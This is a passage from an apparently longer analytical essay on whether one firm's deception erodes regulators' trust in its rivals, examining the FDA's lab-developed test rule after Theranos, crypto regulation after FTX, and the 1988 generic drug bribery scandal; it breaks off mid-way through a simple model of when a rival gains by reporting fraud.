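California could stop Cruise without affecting Waymo because each company held its own permits. When the blood-testing company Theranos fell into disgrace in 2015, the FDA had almost no such permits to suspend. A laboratory could design a test and run it on patients without asking the agency, so preventing another Theranos seemed to require a rule covering every laboratory. The FDA had drafted such a policy a year before the scandal. It adopted a rule in 2024, but a court struck it down within a year.

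### Tests made and used in one laboratory

Many medical tests are kits that manufacturers sell to hospitals and laboratories, and the FDA regulates these kits as medical devices. Unless a test is low-risk, its manufacturer usually has to show before selling it that the test measures what it should (analytical validity) and that the result correctly identifies a patient's condition (clinical validity).

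A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and runs. In 1976, when Congress set up the present system for regulating medical devices, most such tests were simple or served patients with rare diseases, and FDA left them alone. *LDTs*, a history by Gibbs, a lawyer who had petitioned FDA on behalf of laboratories, traces the agency's first claim of authority over them to one sentence in a 1992 draft about other products. FDA kept claiming this authority for decades but mostly chose not to use it.

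The laboratories answer instead to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, which certifies them and inspects them about every two years. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, CMS inspectors check a test's analytical validity in that laboratory but not its clinical validity, and only after patients have begun receiving results. Nobody had a full list of the tests. FDA once estimated that 650 laboratories developed them, while the American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), a trade group, thought that most of the 11,633 laboratories permitted to do so did.

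### How Theranos used the exemption

Theranos opened a certified laboratory in Newark, California, in 2012. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, promised a wide range of tests from a few drops of blood from a finger. The technology was inaccurate, and the company often diluted patients' samples and ran them on modified machines from other manufacturers. Because its tests counted as laboratory-developed, it could use them on patients for about two years without FDA review. The company allegedly misled CMS's inspectors in 2013, but they still cited some violations, which Theranos claimed to have fixed.

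FDA got a closer look at Theranos when the company applied for clearance of some of its tests. In July 2015 it cleared one, for a herpes virus. According to the text of FDA's final rule, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the agency based that clearance on data from Theranos. Data that the company submitted for other tests then raised doubts about their accuracy, and FDA refused to clear them. Less than two months after the clearance, FDA sent investigators to all of the company's sites and alerted CMS.

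In October 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* published its first critical article on Theranos, alleging that the company had cheated on proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyze standard samples so that others can check their results. Holmes denied any deception. CMS then found that nearly a third of the quality-control data from the company's own technology fell outside the range Theranos considered acceptable, according to *Secrets of the Youngest Female Health Care Ex-Billionaire* (Sorscher, 2016), an article for the consumer group Public Citizen.

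In July 2016 CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for at least two years. Theranos voided or corrected tens of thousands of test results, sometimes months before telling the doctors and patients concerned. At least one patient had stopped taking a blood thinner because of a Theranos result.

Holmes later received a prison sentence for misleading investors (Fortune, 2023). Theranos allegedly also misled inspectors and cheated on proficiency tests, but Cruise admitted filing a false report, so the Theranos case is weaker evidence about lying to regulators.

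### A deceiver in favor of regulation

A month after the *Journal*'s article, Lorenzetti (2015) reported in *The FDA to Closely Regulate Lab-Developed Tests* that Holmes supported FDA oversight of laboratory-developed tests and had offered to submit Theranos's own, while most of the industry campaigned against such oversight.

A company's support for FDA's draft policy was weak evidence of its honesty, because a deceptive firm could offer that support as easily as an honest one. The policy would have taken nine years to phase in, and a company could praise it without showing anyone its data. An official might still have taken the support as a sign of honesty, since a company with bad tests would seem to have the most to fear from review.

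Submitting tests to FDA is a better signal, and it hurt Theranos, whose submissions gave the agency its reasons for doubt. But the company could choose which tests to submit, as Alder might choose which pumps to send. The test that FDA cleared only had to show whether a virus was present, which is easier than measuring how much of something is in the blood.

Theranos also had ordinary commercial reasons to want FDA's approval. Companies told Gibbs that review could bring credibility, better reimbursement and easier sales. Most of them still avoided it because they could not predict what data FDA would want, or because each update to a test might need a new application, and neither reason implies that they had something to hide.

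Positions in the wider debate also largely followed each group's interests. FDA's *Discussion Paper on Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2017) lists patient groups, insurers, drug companies and kit makers among those who generally supported its approach, and hospital laboratories and academic medical centers among those who opposed it. Kit makers compete with laboratories whose tests need no approval. A firm's position on a proposed rule is therefore poor evidence of whether it is honest.

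### From the draft policy to its suspension

FDA published its draft on October 3, 2014. Under the plan, most laboratory-developed tests would have needed FDA review within nine years. The next month, ACLA announced that it had hired two prominent litigators to oppose the plan.

On November 16, 2015, a month after the *Journal*'s article, the FDA released a report on 20 laboratory-developed tests that had harmed or may have harmed patients. One breast cancer test missed about a fifth of the patients who needed a particular class of drug, and FDA economists estimated the social cost of each missed case at $775,278. A woman ended a healthy pregnancy after another test falsely indicated a genetic disorder.

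Congress had asked FDA for evidence of harm in the autumn of 2014, so the report may not have been a response to Theranos, though its date makes it look like one. Gibbs told G2 Intelligence, a trade publication, that the report was "obviously timed" for a House hearing the next day. Sachs (2015), in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests*, also suggested that FDA was responding to questions from an earlier hearing.

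The scandal does not appear to have strengthened FDA's position in 2016, when CMS was taking action against Theranos. In April 2016, the House Appropriations Committee directed FDA to "suspend further efforts to finalize" its policy on laboratory-developed tests (LDTs). Del Rio and Perez (2016), in *Regulation Versus Overregulation of LDTs*, report that the committee objected that the policy made a significant change while avoiding the normal rulemaking process. On November 18, ten days after the presidential election, FDA told the industry that it would not finish the policy.

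FDA's January 2017 discussion paper described a milder approach, which would have exempted tests already on the market from most requirements and phased in review of riskier new ones over four years. FDA cited ovarian cancer tests that had led to unnecessary surgery as an example of recent harm. The agency would have kept the power to enforce its requirements against any laboratory that engaged in deceptive promotion, so a company like Theranos could have lost the exemption while honest laboratories kept it.

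### Bills, a rule and a court

The effort then moved to Congress, where a draft bill circulated in March 2017. The VALID Act became the main proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests*, the act would have offered moderate-risk tests a new route to market, under which one certification could cover a group of similar tests from the same developer.

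ProPublica (2023) reported that the bill had gained momentum from the Theranos scandal and the pandemic, and that 2022 seemed to be its best chance. After resistance, Congress dropped it from a larger must-pass bill at the end of that year. ACLA had worked with the sponsors on the text but did not endorse the bill.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration had loosened oversight in August 2020 by limiting the FDA's review of some coronavirus tests made by laboratories. The Biden administration withdrew that policy in November 2021.

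FDA had endorsed the VALID Act. After the bill failed, the agency proposed a rule itself, according to Akin Gump's *FDA’s Proposed Rule on Laboratory Developed Tests* (2023). The proposal added a few words to FDA's regulations to make clear that a test is a device even when a laboratory makes it, and the agency planned to phase in enforcement over four years. The proposal drew about 6,500 comments. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes LDT Regulation, with Significant Exceptions* (2024), FDA kept the new wording but exempted more tests from parts of its enforcement. It estimated the rule's annual benefits at about $3.5 billion, with a range of $1 billion to $11 billion, and its annual costs at about $1.3 billion.

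Laboratories sued within weeks of the final rule's publication in May 2024. The American Clinical Laboratory Association's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that FDA had exceeded its legal authority. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rule on March 31, 2025, according to Jones Day's *Judge Blocks FDA Regulation Of Laboratory-Developed Tests* (2025). Law's *FDA scraps 'Final Rule' classifying LDTs as medical devices* (2025) reported that FDA withdrew it that September. The withdrawal returned laboratories to roughly their position before the 2014 draft.

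### Whether FDA gave Theranos as a reason

When FDA proposed the rule in October 2023, it did not name Theranos in its long explanation of why the rule was necessary or in its 77 references. It relied mainly on studies, complaints, press investigations of other companies and its own experience during the pandemic. Of the first 125 requests from laboratories for emergency authorization of coronavirus tests, 82 had problems in design or validation.

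The final rule does mention Theranos, but in FDA's reply to a commenter who said the agency had not dealt with the company's faulty tests. FDA defended its record by describing the refused applications and the inspections.

Other commenters argued that FDA did not need a rule to deal with "bad actors". FDA agreed that it could already take action against them at any time, but explained that it wanted the rule because nobody could be sure that laboratory-developed tests in general gave accurate results.

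FDA may have had reasons it didn't publish. It could expect a lawsuit, and studies of many laboratories would be stronger evidence in court than one notorious company. Theranos was also an awkward example because FDA had cleared one of its tests. FDA counted 4 worrying tests that it first learned about between 2008 and 2011, then 10, 15 and 23 in the next three four-year periods. The rise began before the scandal, but FDA may have looked harder afterward. But FDA had sought this power since at least 2014, so Theranos can't explain why it wanted it.

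### Was Theranos typical?

Laboratories argued that they should not have to answer for companies that broke the rules. In its own lawsuit, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2024), whose members develop laboratory tests, described their procedures as "robustly validated" and lawful for decades. It had already disputed the FDA's 20 cases in *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015).

Many laboratories also had their tests checked by New York State, which reviews tests before laboratories there, or laboratories receiving samples from there, may use them. The state had reviewed more than 11,000 tests in ten years, perhaps half of all new and modified ones. Del Rio and Perez, who opened their article with Theranos, wanted Congress to strengthen CMS's rules instead of bringing in FDA. They noted that laboratories had offered HIV tests years before FDA-approved kits reached the general market.

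Consumer groups replied that the exemption itself was the problem. Sorscher argued that advance review might have spared tens of thousands of patients. CSPI, a consumer advocacy group, named Theranos first among the scandals that it thought had undermined confidence in many laboratory-developed tests. FDA's record with the company partly supports the groups' argument. The agency refused tests when the data looked bad, but it had to rely on data from Theranos.

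Most of the evidence about other laboratories concerns accuracy. In one study, researchers sent the same samples to 19 laboratories. Only 7 reported every result correctly, and 9 made five or more errors. A reanalysis presented as proof of excellent performance still found only 8 laboratories without errors. The FDA conceded that another study it had cited did not show that laboratories' tests were worse than tests it had authorized. It also acknowledged finding similar problems in coronavirus tests from ordinary manufacturers.

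Theranos was therefore probably unusual in how much it deceived people, but not in offering tests that performed worse than patients had reason to expect. A rule against inaccurate tests would apply to honest but careless laboratories because of their own results, without anyone having to suspect them of lying.

One commenter thought review by peer organizations, a little like the nuclear industry's inspections, would be better than review by FDA. FDA objected that reviewers who judge each other's work may overlook problems and expect the same leniency in return.

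### How the market treated other laboratories

There is little evidence about customers and investors. In 2023, the FDA described laboratory-developed tests as a growing part of the market, which suggests that doctors and patients did not abandon them for long. Gibbs found after the scandal that companies with innovative tests still preferred to avoid FDA review. If customers had begun to insist on approved tests, more companies would probably have wanted approval.

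Shareholders and consumers did sue other testing companies, including Myriad Genetics and Natera, over those companies' own claims about their tests. Growth in the whole market could also hide losses at small laboratories that offered finger-prick tests like those of Theranos. These laboratories would be the most likely to suffer by association.

### Which measures moved

| Measure | What happened to other laboratories | Likely cause |
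|---|---|---|
| Approvals | They could still launch most tests without FDA review. FDA generally required authorization for coronavirus tests. | The pandemic |
| Inspections and data demands | CMS's two-year cycle continued. FDA's plans to collect reports of harm did not take effect. | No clear change |
| Enforcement | FDA warned about particular tests, such as ovarian cancer screening in 2016 and a genetic test in 2019. | Concerns about those tests |
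| New rules | FDA adopted a rule in 2024 and withdrew it in 2025. | A plan that predated the scandal, the failure of the VALID Act and experience in the pandemic |

Any small effect that the table misses is most likely in enforcement. FDA had sent letters to genetic testing companies as early as 2010, so its later warnings were not new, but officials may have issued them more readily after Theranos. CMS inspectors may also have asked harder questions, though they visited no more often than before.

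The scandal's best-documented influence was on the VALID Act, though ProPublica credits the pandemic as well. The political account fits this history better than the idea that regulator trust is shared. FDA had a written plan before Theranos was exposed, but well-organized laboratories and the House committee that controlled the agency's budget opposed it. The reforms of 1938 had also met organized opposition, but more than 100 people had died within weeks of taking a single product. The harm to Theranos's patients was mostly wrong test results, and many could not have known their results were wrong until the company voided them.

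## How long does the loss of trust last? FTX and crypto

The Theranos scandal changed little for other laboratories. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 seems at first glance to have done its competitors far more harm. Within seven months the SEC had sued both Binance, the world's largest exchange, and Coinbase, the largest in the United States, but by June 2025 it had dropped both cases. Either officials' trust recovered in about two and a half years, or something other than trust explains their decisions.

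Crypto assets such as bitcoin are digital tokens, and a network of computers keeps a shared record of who owns them. People buy and sell tokens on exchanges and often leave them stored there. Breydo, in *Contagion. FTX, A Sector’s Crisis & Crypto’s Silent Victims*, argues that the big exchanges and crypto lenders were financial institutions. They ran markets, acted as brokers, held customers' assets and traded for themselves, jobs that ordinary finance keeps separate. American regulators left them almost entirely unsupervised.

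### Where the customers' money went

Sam Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX two years later. Many customers who deposited dollars at FTX were paying them into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX's software automatically closed the positions of customers whose losses had used up their collateral, but its programmers had written in an exception for Alameda, which could eventually owe the exchange up to $65 billion without being closed out. Alameda spent customers' deposits on trading losses, venture investments, property, loans to executives and political donations. When customers asked for their money back, about $8 billion was missing.

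A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts when FTX failed, but they missed the subsequent rise in crypto prices.

### What Bankman-Fried told Washington

Bankman-Fried testified to committees of both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022. He falsely told lawmakers that FTX kept customers' assets separate from its own. He also praised the software that monitored customers' risks around the clock, without mentioning Alameda's exemption. That omission also mattered to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets. FTX had asked the CFTC to let its American subsidiary offer futures bought with borrowed money directly to customers, without a broker, and the proposal depended on the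 same kind of automatic software.

Sam Bankman-Fried was lobbying for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in August 2022 that would have given the CFTC power over trading in bitcoin and similar tokens. A commentary in Fortune (2022) argued that his legislative strategy would have given him "a regulatory moat" and let him dominate the American market. It also reported, citing unnamed Washington insiders, that he sought control of the lender BlockFi partly to extend BlockFi's settlement with the SEC to FTX. According to prosecutors, he used customers' money to pay for more than $100 million in campaign contributions.

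The same commentary accused the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, of having been fooled like nearly everyone else. Corey Frayer, Gensler's senior adviser on crypto from 2021 until January 2025, gave a different account in Bankless' *Inside Gary Gensler's SEC* (2025), an interview on a pro-crypto podcast. He described a conversation between Gensler and Bankman-Fried that became "a yelling match". FTX wanted to keep all its businesses on one platform, and the SEC refused. Frayer said that the SEC's staff had serious concerns about this structure before anyone uncovered the fraud, and that members of Congress sent angry letters when the agency looked into FTX.

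Frayer has a reputation to defend, and worrying about a company's structure is different from knowing that it is stealing. But if he is right, the SEC already had little trust in FTX before the exposure. The exposure most embarrassed FTX's supporters in Congress.

### A rival announces a sale

On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of the firm's $14.6 billion in assets was FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, Binance's chief executive, announced that Binance would sell its own FTT, worth more than $500 million. Binance had received the tokens in 2021, when FTX bought back its stake.

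The price of FTT collapsed, and customers withdrew about $6 billion in three days. FTX stopped paying out withdrawals on November 8. Binance signed a nonbinding agreement to buy FTX but backed out the next day after reviewing its books, citing reports that FTX had mishandled customers' funds. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

Zhao described the sale as ordinary risk management, but he added that Binance would not support people who lobbied against other companies behind their backs. Anyone who only wanted a good price for $500 million of tokens would have sold them quietly, because an announcement was certain to push the price down. Zhao could answer that onlookers had already noticed the tokens moving. Binance, which was reacting to a journalist's report and does not seem to have known that customers' money was missing, made its doubts public instead of taking them to a regulator.

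Zhao's move looks more like competition than policing, although it exposed the fraud faster than any official did. He may also have underestimated how much suspicion it would bring on Binance. The SEC sued Binance in June 2023, accusing it of mixing customers' funds with those of a company Zhao controlled. That November, Binance pleaded guilty to anti-money-laundering violations and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Prosecutors had been investigating Binance since 2018, however, so FTX's collapse can't explain the criminal case.

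### Debts, distrust and the earlier failures

Some companies failed after FTX collapsed because FTX owed them money. BlockFi had lent to Alameda and kept assets at FTX, and it went bankrupt within three weeks. This was financial contagion, and it is not evidence of the contagion effect, because BlockFi would have been short of cash even if everyone had still believed it was honest.

Silvergate, a California bank that served crypto companies, is a better example of suspicion spreading. FTX accounted for less than a tenth of its deposits from crypto customers. Crypto customers still withdrew about two thirds of their deposits in the last three months of 2022, and the bank announced in March 2023 that it would close. These customers may have doubted the bank, or needed cash because their own customers were leaving.

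The crypto industry was also in trouble before FTX collapsed. TerraUSD, a token designed to be worth a dollar, collapsed in May 2022, and the lenders Celsius and Voyager went bankrupt in July. Breydo counts more than a dozen major bankruptcies and dates the start of the crash to the middle of 2022. Bitcoin fell from a peak near $70,000 in late 2021 to about $21,000 just before the run on FTX and about $16,000 afterward, so roughly nine tenths of the fall came before the run.

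Some of the earlier failures also involved deception. A jury found Terraform Labs, the company behind TerraUSD, liable for defrauding investors, and the founder of Celsius went to prison. Officials who had become suspicious of crypto by 2023 had several reasons to be, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of FTX from the rest.

### Crypto firms that had deceived nobody

#### Approvals and rules

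The bill that Bankman-Fried had backed died when that Congress ended in January 2023. FTX's collapse seems to have hurt the bill, because the man behind the deception had been its best-known advocate. Kingdon's account of policy windows would lead one to expect the opposite, that a disaster helps a bill already waiting. The bill would have required exchanges to protect customers' funds, so its failure spared FTX's rivals a set of duties but also left them without the clear rules many wanted.

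In February 2023 the SEC proposed stricter rules on how investment advisers store clients' assets, including crypto, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 without adopting it. In January 2024 it approved 11 funds that hold bitcoin and trade like shares, after rejecting more than 20 similar proposals since 2018. The approvals were not a sign of returning trust, because a court had ruled against one of the rejections, the commissioners split three to two, and the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said the decision implied nothing about other crypto assets.

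Other governments tightened their rules, though FTX was often not the reason. The European Union's general law on crypto was proposed in 2020, and negotiators had agreed on its main terms by June 2022, five months before FTX failed. The Bahamas, which had licensed FTX, rewrote its crypto law in 2024. Japan had required exchanges to separate customers' assets after earlier failures there, and FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their money again by February 2023. FTX's CFTC-regulated subsidiary in the United States also still had its customers' funds. Customers of both businesses were safe, even though the wider group was fraudulent, because regulators had required separation and checked it.

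#### Banks

In January 2023 the three federal bank regulators jointly warned banks about fraud, volatility and contagion in crypto. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, went further and privately wrote to 24 banks, asking them to pause crypto activities or not to expand them. A crypto company with clean books could therefore lose its bank, or fail to find one, without learning that an official had intervened. The FDIC began sending these letters in March 2022, eight months before FTX collapsed, so the collapse did not start the policy, though it may have made the FDIC readier to send more of them.

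#### Enforcement

*SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, an annual count by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, is the most complete record of the SEC's crypto cases. A later edition gives the figure for 2025.

| Year | New SEC crypto cases | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 | Gensler became chair in April |
| 2022 | 30 | SEC announced a larger crypto unit in May; FTX collapsed in November |
| 2023 | 47 | SEC sued Binance and Coinbase in June |
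| 2024 | 33 | Presidential election in November |
| 2025 | 13 | Gensler left in January |

Much of the jump to 47 cases in 2023 might have happened without FTX. Cases had already risen by half in 2022, and the SEC had decided to enlarge its crypto staff six months before the collapse. Someone extending the trend from 2021 to 2022 would have predicted 40 or 45 cases in 2023.

Many of these cases also accused the defendants of fraud, so they don't show that honest firms suffered. Under Gensler the SEC brought 125 crypto cases, 42 of them without alleging fraud. Under the previous chair, Jay Clayton, who served for nearly as long, it brought 70, 32 of them without alleging fraud. Cases without a fraud allegation rose by about a third, while fraud cases more than doubled. Three of the 2024 cases concerned FTX's collapse and targeted an audit firm, a compliance firm and an investment adviser.

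Coinbase is the clearest example of a rival with a better record. It was a listed company with audited accounts, and the SEC accused it of running an unregistered exchange, not of stealing or lying. But Coinbase, like FTX, combined an exchange with other businesses, and the SEC had objected to that combination since 2021.

### Frayer's account of the plan that failed

Frayer makes the most direct claim that FTX changed the regulatory climate. His claim is narrower than the one sometimes attributed to him, that FTX stopped crypto regulation.

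When Gensler's team arrived in 2021, Frayer said, it thought suing the issuers of 10,000 tokens one at a time would waste its resources, so it wanted to persuade a few trading platforms to register. It expected competitors to follow, because a registered platform would have the advantage of being the safe place to trade. Existing crypto companies would not split up their businesses, so talks with them failed regardless of FTX. Traditional financial firms were more promising, and the staff had worked out rule changes that dealt with most of the technical problems these firms raised.

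Then FTX collapsed, before the plan was public or any firm had signed up. The traditional firms "didn't want to have anything to do with crypto after that", Frayer said, and the effort fizzled out in late 2022.

If so, a gentler kind of regulation lost the companies that would have used it because honest firms lost interest in the industry, not because the regulator stopped trusting them. That left lawsuits as the SEC's main tool, which may be how FTX contributed to the cases of 2023. No draft of the plan is public, and Frayer had a motive for describing one, because crypto companies have long complained that the SEC invited them to register when they had no workable way to do so. Some of them believe the meetings were a trap, which Frayer denies.

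Frayer's interviewers pressed him on whether an honest company could have proved itself. They gave the example of Uniswap, a trading system that runs on published code and never holds customers' assets, and argued that anyone could see in advance that it could not take customers' deposits as FTX had. Frayer replied that regulators can't judge beforehand who the good actors are, and noted that many people had thought Bankman-Fried was one. He added that the SEC had about 4,800 employees to oversee securities worth $125 trillion, and could not audit every platform's code.

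Frayer also insisted that a company's good character was irrelevant because the securities laws apply to everyone who does the same kind of business. On that view, the SEC would have sued Coinbase even if it had believed everything Coinbase said.

After FTX collapsed, Binance and other exchanges published lists of the tokens they held as proof that they were sound, sometimes with an accountant's report. But a list of assets does not show whether a company can repay its customers, because it may owe more than it holds. In December 2022 the accounting firm Mazars stopped reporting on crypto clients' holdings, so even sound exchanges found it harder to get an outsider to vouch for them.

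### What token prices can show

Event studies have not settled how much damage failures like FTX do compared with government action. *Sentiment Without Structure* (Farzulla, 2026) compared 8 failures of exchanges and other crypto infrastructure, including FTX and TerraUSD, with 7 harsh government actions, such as the SEC's lawsuits and China's bans. It followed four tokens from 5 days before each event to 30 days after.

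| | 8 infrastructure failures | 7 enforcement events |
|---|---|---|
| Average abnormal return | −7.6% | −11.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | −25.8% to +11.3% | −31.0% to +10.7% |

The difference is 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −25.3 to +30.9, so enforcement could be much worse for prices than a failure, or much better. Neither average is distinguishable from zero. Leaving out FTX or TerraUSD did not reverse the sign of the result. Farzulla treats the work as a source of hypotheses, and 15 events can support little more than that.

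The paper also shows how noisy these prices are. After eight events that should have been good news for crypto, such as the approval of the bitcoin funds, the tokens fell by 14.3% on average, more than after the lawsuits. Half of the eight events came within 30 days of bad news.

Saggu, Ante and Kopiec, in *The Unintended Consequences of SEC Crypto Enforcement Actions*, report a firmer result. When the SEC declared particular tokens to be securities between 2017 and 2023, their prices fell by 5.2% in three days and 17.2% in 30 days. The paper's summary does not give the number of tokens or announcements, so the figures are hard to weigh. The SEC also named many tokens at once in its 2023 lawsuits, so the observations are not independent. The result shows that being named by the SEC lowers a token's price, but not that tokens the SEC left alone fell too, although the three researchers think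 that large tokens were exposed to contagion.

Neither study measures how FTX affected rival companies. A token's price is not the value of an exchange, and the market is hard to adjust for because it is mostly bitcoin, which also fell after the collapse.

### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20, 2025, and Gensler left the SEC the same day. The agency dropped its investigation of Uniswap and its lawsuit against Coinbase in February, and its lawsuit against Binance in May. In April the Federal Reserve and the FDIC withdrew their post-FTX warnings to banks. The SEC began 13 crypto cases in 2025, the fewest since 2017, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration*. Five of those came in January, before Gensler left, according to Chernin's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*. *From Enforcement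 to Empowerment*, a note by the law firm Katten, described the change of course as still under way in April 2026.

Excluding the settlement with Terraform Labs, penalties fell by about two thirds from 2024 to 2025, in line with the fall in the number of cases. The settlement made up $4.55 billion of the 2024 total. With it included, the $142 million that defendants paid in 2025 was under 3% of the year before.

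In July 2025 Congress also passed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of tokens and publish a monthly breakdown of their reserves, examined by an accounting firm. Eighteen Senate Democrats voted for the bill.

### Rebuilt trust or a new government

The SEC's reversal shows none of the signs of renewed trust in crypto companies. Renewed trust should have followed new evidence of candor, such as better audits or a record of full disclosure, and the change should have been gradual and shared by officials of both parties. Instead, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase within weeks of the change of president, although Coinbase still had the same combined business as when the SEC sued. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on corporate liability, cited reporting that the gentler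 approach started "at the very top".

Some signs of softening appeared before the 2024 election. The SEC brought 14 fewer crypto cases in 2024 than in 2023, but more than half of the 2024 cases came in September and October, so the agency was hardly losing interest. In May 2024 the House passed a bill on crypto markets with 71 Democratic votes. This suggests that within 18 months of FTX's collapse some politicians had stopped holding it against the industry, though an election was approaching and the industry had a great deal of money to spend on it.

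The stablecoin law is the best evidence of something like rebuilt trust, because it won votes from both parties and outsiders can check an issuer's reserves. Lawmakers can therefore rely more on a count of assets than on a company's word.

Broader trading rules have made less progress. The Clarity Act would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, with the larger share going to the CFTC, a much smaller agency. The 2022 bill had also favored the CFTC. The House passed a version of the Clarity Act in 2025. On September 15, 2026, a Senate vote to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) attributes the defeat to entrenched Democratic opposition and explains that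 without a statute, crypto regulation can change with whoever controls the White House. Opponents thought the bill's safeguards were too weak.

The effect of political money is harder to judge than that of the change of government. In 2024 the industry's political committees spent heavily to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of crypto, and he lost. But Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway. When Brown ran again in 2026, crypto groups spent more than $40 million to support his opponent and another $24 million against him (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*), but he won. The industry's candidates lost most of the contested races it spent money on that year. Money apparently could not overcome a strong year for Democrats, which makes it less likely that money alone produced the industry's victories in 2024. The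 spending may still have gained attention for the industry's bills.

Daodu (2026) points out in *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* that the Clarity Act will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Democrats take over both chambers that month. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico report that crypto lobbyists trying to repair relations with Democrats have met "a wall of resentment". The resentment it describes, four years after FTX failed, is over the campaign against Brown.

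## Will a rival expose the deception? The generic drug scandal

Binance helped bring down FTX by announcing a sale of tokens, but it didn't take its doubts to a regulator. Mylan, a generic drug maker in Pittsburgh, did go to the government. In June 1988 it gave a US House subcommittee evidence that competitors were bribing FDA officials. Investigators who followed up the bribes also found that companies had faked drug tests. FDA approved 684 generic drugs in 1988 but 60 in 1990, and Mylan had to wait for approvals along with its competitors.

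### Why companies paid for speed

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine, usually one whose patent has run out. Under a 1984 law, its maker can file a shorter application instead of repeating the original clinical trials. The application describes how the company makes the drug and includes evidence that the copy is equivalent to the original. To get this evidence, companies usually give volunteers both products and compare the drug levels in their blood.

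An early approval could be worth millions. Mylan had expected to be the first to sell a generic version of ibuprofen, but it came sixth. At a hearing in May 1989, it told the subcommittee that it had lost an estimated $10 million in sales as a result. The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter on drug regulation, reported on the hearing at length.

At FDA, a supervisor assigned each application to a chemist and could later reassign it, so one official could delay a company's drug without rejecting it. Mylan said this had happened to its version of clonidine, a drug for high blood pressure. Its chairman, Roy McKnight, testified that the first reviewer had almost finished when the application went to a second, who started again. When she recommended approval, her supervisor, Charles Chang, left the file on a shelf for two months and then gave it to a third reviewer, who also started again. FDA approved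 the drug in June 1987, 31 months after Mylan had applied. A different chemist took nine months to review a Mylan product that combined clonidine with another drug.

A competitor, Par, received approval for clonidine in November 1985. A grand jury later indicted a former Par vice president for bribing an FDA official.

### The garbage search

Mylan first complained to the director of the generic drugs division. According to McKnight, the director refused to step in and became more hostile. In March 1987 a former FDA chemist told the company that competitors were paying for faster reviews and that officials were deliberately obstructing Mylan's.

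Mylan then hired private detectives. One of them searched Chang's household garbage on collection nights and put it back before the truck came, according to a former FDA official's recollections in Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014). Together, the garbage and the detectives' photographs strongly suggested that generic drug companies were giving Chang valuable gifts.

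The former official remembered the evidence going to FDA, which had been unwilling to investigate without proof. But the subcommittee's chairman, John Dingell, said at the hearing that Mylan had brought it to Congress. *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process* (1992), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, FDA's parent department, also records that the subcommittee received the allegations in June 1988 and passed on the criminal ones. Congress was the more sensible choice for Mylan, because the people it was accusing worked for FDA.

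### From bribes to false tests

In July 1989, Dingell said that seven of the 30 chemists and information officers in FDA's generic drugs division had accepted gifts or offers of gifts from companies (Pink Sheet, *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*). Chang and a colleague had already pleaded guilty and resigned. Companies had paid in cash and cars, and one FDA employee had sold confidential formulas to competitors.

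The false tests came to light only after this. Bolar, a generic company, wanted to show that its copy of Dyazide, a drug for high blood pressure, was equivalent to the original. It emptied Dyazide capsules into its own capsule shells, so it was testing Dyazide against itself and was bound to get a match, however poor its own product was. Other companies put a new coating on brand-name tablets and submitted them for testing, or kept two sets of manufacturing instructions, one for the factory and one for the FDA. Some made up figures on how well their drugs kept. Officials called these "graphite" data because someone had apparently written them with a pencil.

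Par deceived an inspector by handing over samples from a different batch than it claimed. Par itself disclosed the switch to FDA and the subcommittee in July 1989, two days after it stopped shipping the drug, according to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*.

Twenty-nine people, including five FDA employees, and eight companies had pleaded guilty or been convicted by July 1992. Lachman Consultants puts the final count at 70 people and 22 companies, with more than $50 million in fines.

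Mylan testified about delays and favoritism in drug approvals. A competitor can see which company wins approval first, and has good reason to wonder why when it loses, but it can't see what happens in another company's laboratory. Mylan exposed the misconduct that was hurting it, while government investigators found the deception about the drugs.

### When it pays a rival to speak

In the worked example of hiding, one of five equal firms concealed an incident. Exposure would cost the industry $200 million in lost trust, or $40 million for each firm, and the chance of exposure was one half. Now suppose one of the four honest rivals finds out.

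If the rival tells the regulator, exposure is certain and it loses its 40. It also gains b in extra business, meaning business it would not have won if the truth had come out some other way, and it suffers r in retaliation. If it keeps quiet, it has an even chance of losing 40, so silence costs an expected 20. It speaks only when b − r − 40 is better than −20, that is, when

b − r > 20

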